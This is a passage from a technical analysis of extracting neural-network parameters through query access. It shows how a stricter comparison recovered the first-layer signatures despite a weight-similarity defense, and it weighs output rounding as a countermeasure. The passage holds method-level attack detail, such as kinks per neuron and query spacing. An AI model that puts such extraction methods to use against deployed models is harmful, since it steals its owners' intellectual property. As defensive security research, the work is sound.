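They replaced the comparison with a stricter one that uses the bias and all the weights available in both measurements. The original attack had recovered none of the first-layer signatures in the six networks, but with the new comparison it recovered all of them, with a relative error of at most 2·10⁻⁷. It needed only about three kinks per neuron, from 27 for the network of width 8 to about 200 for the one of width 64. The defended networks were the same in both tests, so the 48-hour result was due to a weakness in the program, not a barrier in the networks' functions.

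This evidence covers first-layer signatures, widths from 8 to 64, and a single numerical output that the extractor receives at full precision. It does not include complete extraction of the protected networks or show what would happen if the extractor received only labels. Within these limits, it shows that a network can have many similar weight vectors and still have hyperplanes that an extractor can distinguish. The "distance" condition in Definition 1 excludes the nearly parallel hyperplanes that the penalty encourages, but one-hidden-layer extraction does not need that condition.

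### Rounded outputs

Owners can also reduce the precision of the answers. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) tested this defense against an attack that solves equations for a model's parameters. Rounding class probabilities to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it still performed far better than training a substitute on class labels alone.

A rounded output changes only in jumps, so it has no slopes to measure and the exact theorems do not apply to it. In practice, an extractor can still estimate slopes, but it must space its queries farther apart. With outputs rounded to four decimals, the spacing must be at least 0.01 to keep the error in a slope below 0.01. Wu and colleagues report that Noman and co-authors overcame rounding by measuring slopes over longer intervals. Successful extraction from labels also suggests that rounding does not prevent extraction,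 since a label contains even less information than a rounded score.

Longer steps require a larger margin, however, so similar neurons might matter after all. In the protected networks, double crossings already occurred in up to 3.4 per cent of probes at a step of 0.001, and steps ten times as long would cross more boundaries. Rounding and the similarity penalty could therefore be more effective together than separately. Wu and colleagues did not test the combination because their setting excludes altering the outputs. Even if the combination prevented the extractor from separating two similar neurons, one merged neuron might replace both with little error on typical inputs, as 2φ(x + s/2) does for φ(x) + φ(x + s).
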